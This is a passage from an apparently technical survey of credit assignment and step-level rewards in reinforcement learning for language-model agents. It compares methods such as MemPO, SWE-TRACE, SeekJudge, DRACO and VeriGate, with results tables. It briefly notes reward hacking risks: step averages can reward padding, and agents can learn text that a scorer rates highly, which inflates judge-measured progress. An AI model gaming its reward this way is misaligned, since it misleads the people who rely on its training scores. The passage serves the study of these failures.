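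But accurate totals don't guarantee accurate step scores, as Early and colleagues found with their reward models. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that an earlier model of this type averaged only 23.8 on ProcessBench, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. Counting only the tokens in the current step raised this to 25.4. The paper's own method, which learns values for partial responses, did better under both scoring procedures.

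### When a tool or a user replies

Writing a token extends the text in a predictable way, but a search engine or a user can reply in many ways. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the value terms no longer cancel when replies are unpredictable, so the log-ratios give only an approximate reward. For ordinary advantages, *Skill or Luck?* (2024) identifies the missing part as luck, the corresponding effects of the environment's random moves. The return is the average return plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill) plus luck.

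Suppose a search finds the right document half the time, and the agent succeeds when the search does and fails otherwise. The average verdict is 0.5, so a successful episode, with a verdict of 1, is 0.5 above average. The agent's advantages in that episode add up to 0, and the extra 0.5 comes from luck in the search.

Chance in an episode's outcome breaks the identity for token rewards, but the argument for training on the verdict still holds. GRPO reinforces every token in a lucky episode and discourages every token in an unlucky one. These effects cancel on average, so chance makes the updates noisier without changing the training goal.

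### Agents that don't keep the whole history

The first step of the argument fails more seriously when an agent shortens its history. In *MemPO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that writes a short memory at each step, then reasons and calls a tool. At the next step, it sees only the question and the previous step's content. If the memory of a long report doesn't mention units, the editor's verdict depends on a fact that the agent can't see. A judge can still read the complete transcript, but it is no longer the agent's state.

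In principle, the agent can learn to remember what matters, because writing the memory is also an action. A policy gradient can reinforce writing memories that lead to good verdicts. In effect, the agent then learns its own state augmentation. But one verdict per episode provides little information about what to write in a particular memory.

MemPO therefore gives each memory an extra reward, based on the model's probability of producing the correct answer from that memory alone. On tasks that combine ten questions, this probability rose over the first ten steps for agents trained with the extra reward and fell for agents trained with plain GRPO.

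The next table compares MemPO with a GRPO agent that kept its full context. The scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answers. Both agents trained partly on two-question tasks.

| Questions per task | GRPO, full context | MemPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| 6 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 24.2 |

MemPO also used about a quarter as many tokens. When given more of its history, the agent did slightly better on short tasks but worse on long ones. A model can therefore have a fact in its context and still fail to use it.

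A drawback of the memory reward is that the agent no longer maximises only the verdict. The reward also favours facts that help predict the answer, so it wouldn't encourage the agent to record that it had already used its one permitted call to a paid service.

### One score for thousands of tokens

Even if the agent has a perfect memory, the third step of the argument can require a lot of data. Suppose one choice early in an episode raises the chance of passing from 49% to 51%. If the agent makes that choice in half of its episodes, the difference in pass rates reaches two standard errors only after about 10,000 episodes. A reliable judge of that step might recognise the better choice at once.

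GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails, as in the 20-step lock. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how common this was for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, every attempt failed on 45.6% of the problems in one mathematics set and 82.9% in a harder set. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

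Several systems from 2026 therefore give the agent more information than a single pass or fail. Most also change the objective, to varying degrees.

### Adding detail to the whole-episode score

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, train agents to fix bugs in software. A language model writes a rubric for each bug, covering matters such as which functions the agent should change and how many steps it should need. Another model scores the completed trajectory against the rubric. If s is this score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

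$$R=\gamma\,\mathbb{I}(\text{all tests pass})+(1-\gamma)\,s,\qquad \tfrac12<\gamma<1.$$

Every token still gets the same advantage, but failed attempts now receive different scores. Because γ is greater than one half, every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one.

This ranking of trajectories doesn't hold for policies. With γ = 0.6, a policy that passes 50% of the time with an average rubric score of 0.2 earns 0.38, while one that passes 40% of the time with an average score of 0.9 earns 0.60. The objective still scores the whole episode, but it differs from the pass rate.

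On a benchmark of 500 real software issues, adding the rubric raised the success rate from 36.2% to 38.9% for a small model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a larger one. These gains are 12 to 14 issues, little more than the sampling error of a single test run. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, train agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Their judge scores the trajectory and each of its N steps, and the reward is

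$$R=S^{\text{traj}}+\frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}S^{\text{step}}_k.$$

The agent now maximises the overall score plus the average quality of its steps, which is a different goal from the verdict. An average can reward padding, because extra good steps dilute a harmful one. If a good step scored 1 and a harmful one 0, one harmful step would lower the average by 0.1 in a ten-step episode but by 0.05 in a twenty-step one. This would poorly suit a rule that one violation fails the episode.

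In tests with presentation software, agents succeeded on 35.9% of tasks when the judge gave only a pass or fail, 33.6% with a graded score, and 38.8% with the step average added. The standard deviation between repeated runs was about 2 points, so the 2.9-point gain over pass or fail could easily be noise. Across two models and three types of task, the full reward beat training on the benchmark's own rules by an average of 3.3 points, even though the tests used those same rules to measure success.

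Some of the apparent progress during training was false. For one of the two models, the pass rate rose by 13.7 points according to SeekJudge but by 9.5 according to the benchmark's rules. With a rival judge, the gains were 30.1 and 5.1 points. These agents also kept only two images in their history, so the verdicts on their episodes could depend on screens they no longer saw.

### Moving credit between steps

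In DRACO, a judge writes criteria for each task and cites the steps that decide each one. The score for an episode is the number of passed criteria minus the number of failed ones, divided by their total. A criterion can cover the whole episode. For example, the judge could fail a report because two parts use inconsistent units, and cite both parts.

The quality of a step, $Q_j$, is the share of the criteria citing it that passed. In episodes with a positive advantage, steps of higher quality get more of the credit, and in episodes with a negative advantage, steps of lower quality get more of the blame. If N is the total number of tokens, $n_j$ the number in step j, and $w_j$ is $Q_j$ for a good episode or $1-Q_j$ for a bad one, each token in the step gets

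$$a_j=A_i\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a successful episode has an advantage of 1 and three equally long steps with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The tokens in those steps get weights of 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1 each. The total weight is the same, and no weight changes sign.

Keeping the total credit the same doesn't guarantee that the agent still maximises the verdict, though. Suppose an exploratory step looks bad on its own but makes later success more likely. If the step gets no credit in good episodes and extra blame in bad ones, the agent learns to avoid it, whereas giving every step equal credit would reinforce it on average.

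In practice, the reallocation helped. Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to use simulated apps, and these are the success rates on 168 test tasks:

| Training signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 69.4% |
| Pass or fail on the benchmark's tests | 80.0% |
| Fixed criteria, equal credit | 81.1% |
| Fixed criteria, credit by step | 81.9% |
| Criteria written for each task, equal credit | 82.1% |
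| Criteria written for each task, credit by step | 85.3% |

Gandhi and colleagues argue that step credit needs criteria specific enough to identify particular steps. They also warn that better results don't prove that the credit went to the right steps. They repeated the tests but not the training, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective more directly. Each step's reward is the episode's outcome (1 or −1) plus λ times the average of three judgements of that step (each 1 or −1). With λ = 1, a step that the judge approves all three times in a failed episode gets 0, and so does a step that it rejects all three times in a successful one. The outcome is therefore only part of what the agent maximises.

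On a text-based household game, success was 48.0% with λ = ¼, 54.1% with λ = 1 and 53.3% with λ = 4. In a separate comparison on the same game, the combined reward with a fixed judge raised success from 39.0% to 51.1%. Training the judge alongside the agent raised it to 55.6%, and also adjusting task difficulty raised it to 60.2%.

For computer tasks, training on the improved judge's step scores alone beat training on outcomes alone. The judge had learned partly from outcomes, so its scores could reflect a step's later effects. But it saw only a summary of earlier actions and the two latest images, so it could miss a conflict with something the summary left out.

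SeekJudge also tested giving each step its own score. Across the six combinations of model and task type, test success changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points, with no consistent gain.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate uses step scores only as a backup. If some attempts at a mathematics problem succeed and others fail, VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO to the verdicts. If they all fail, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, relative to the other steps in the group. The verdict is thus the objective whenever it distinguishes between attempts. In the remaining groups, the agent maximises a sum of step scores instead, which can favour longer solutions if the scores are positive.

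Agrawal and colleagues argue against combining step scores into one number for the whole solution, such as their product or minimum. One mistaken score can then distort the reward for every token, and the agent can learn to produce text that the scorer rates highly. Taking the product applies the all-success rule from earlier sections to uncertain estimates, so twenty correct steps that each score 0.95 give a solution score of only 0.36.

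The following figures are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Separate step scores only | 21.7% |
| Verdict, or the product if all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Verdict, or separate step scores if all attempts fail | 27.8% |

Collapsing the step scores hurt performance badly when they replaced the verdict, but lowered it by only about one point when they served as a backup. Giving the verdict priority therefore mattered more than keeping the step scores separate. More than two thirds of VeriGate's gain over the verdict alone came from one of the six benchmarks. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average rose only from 42.0% to 43.6%.
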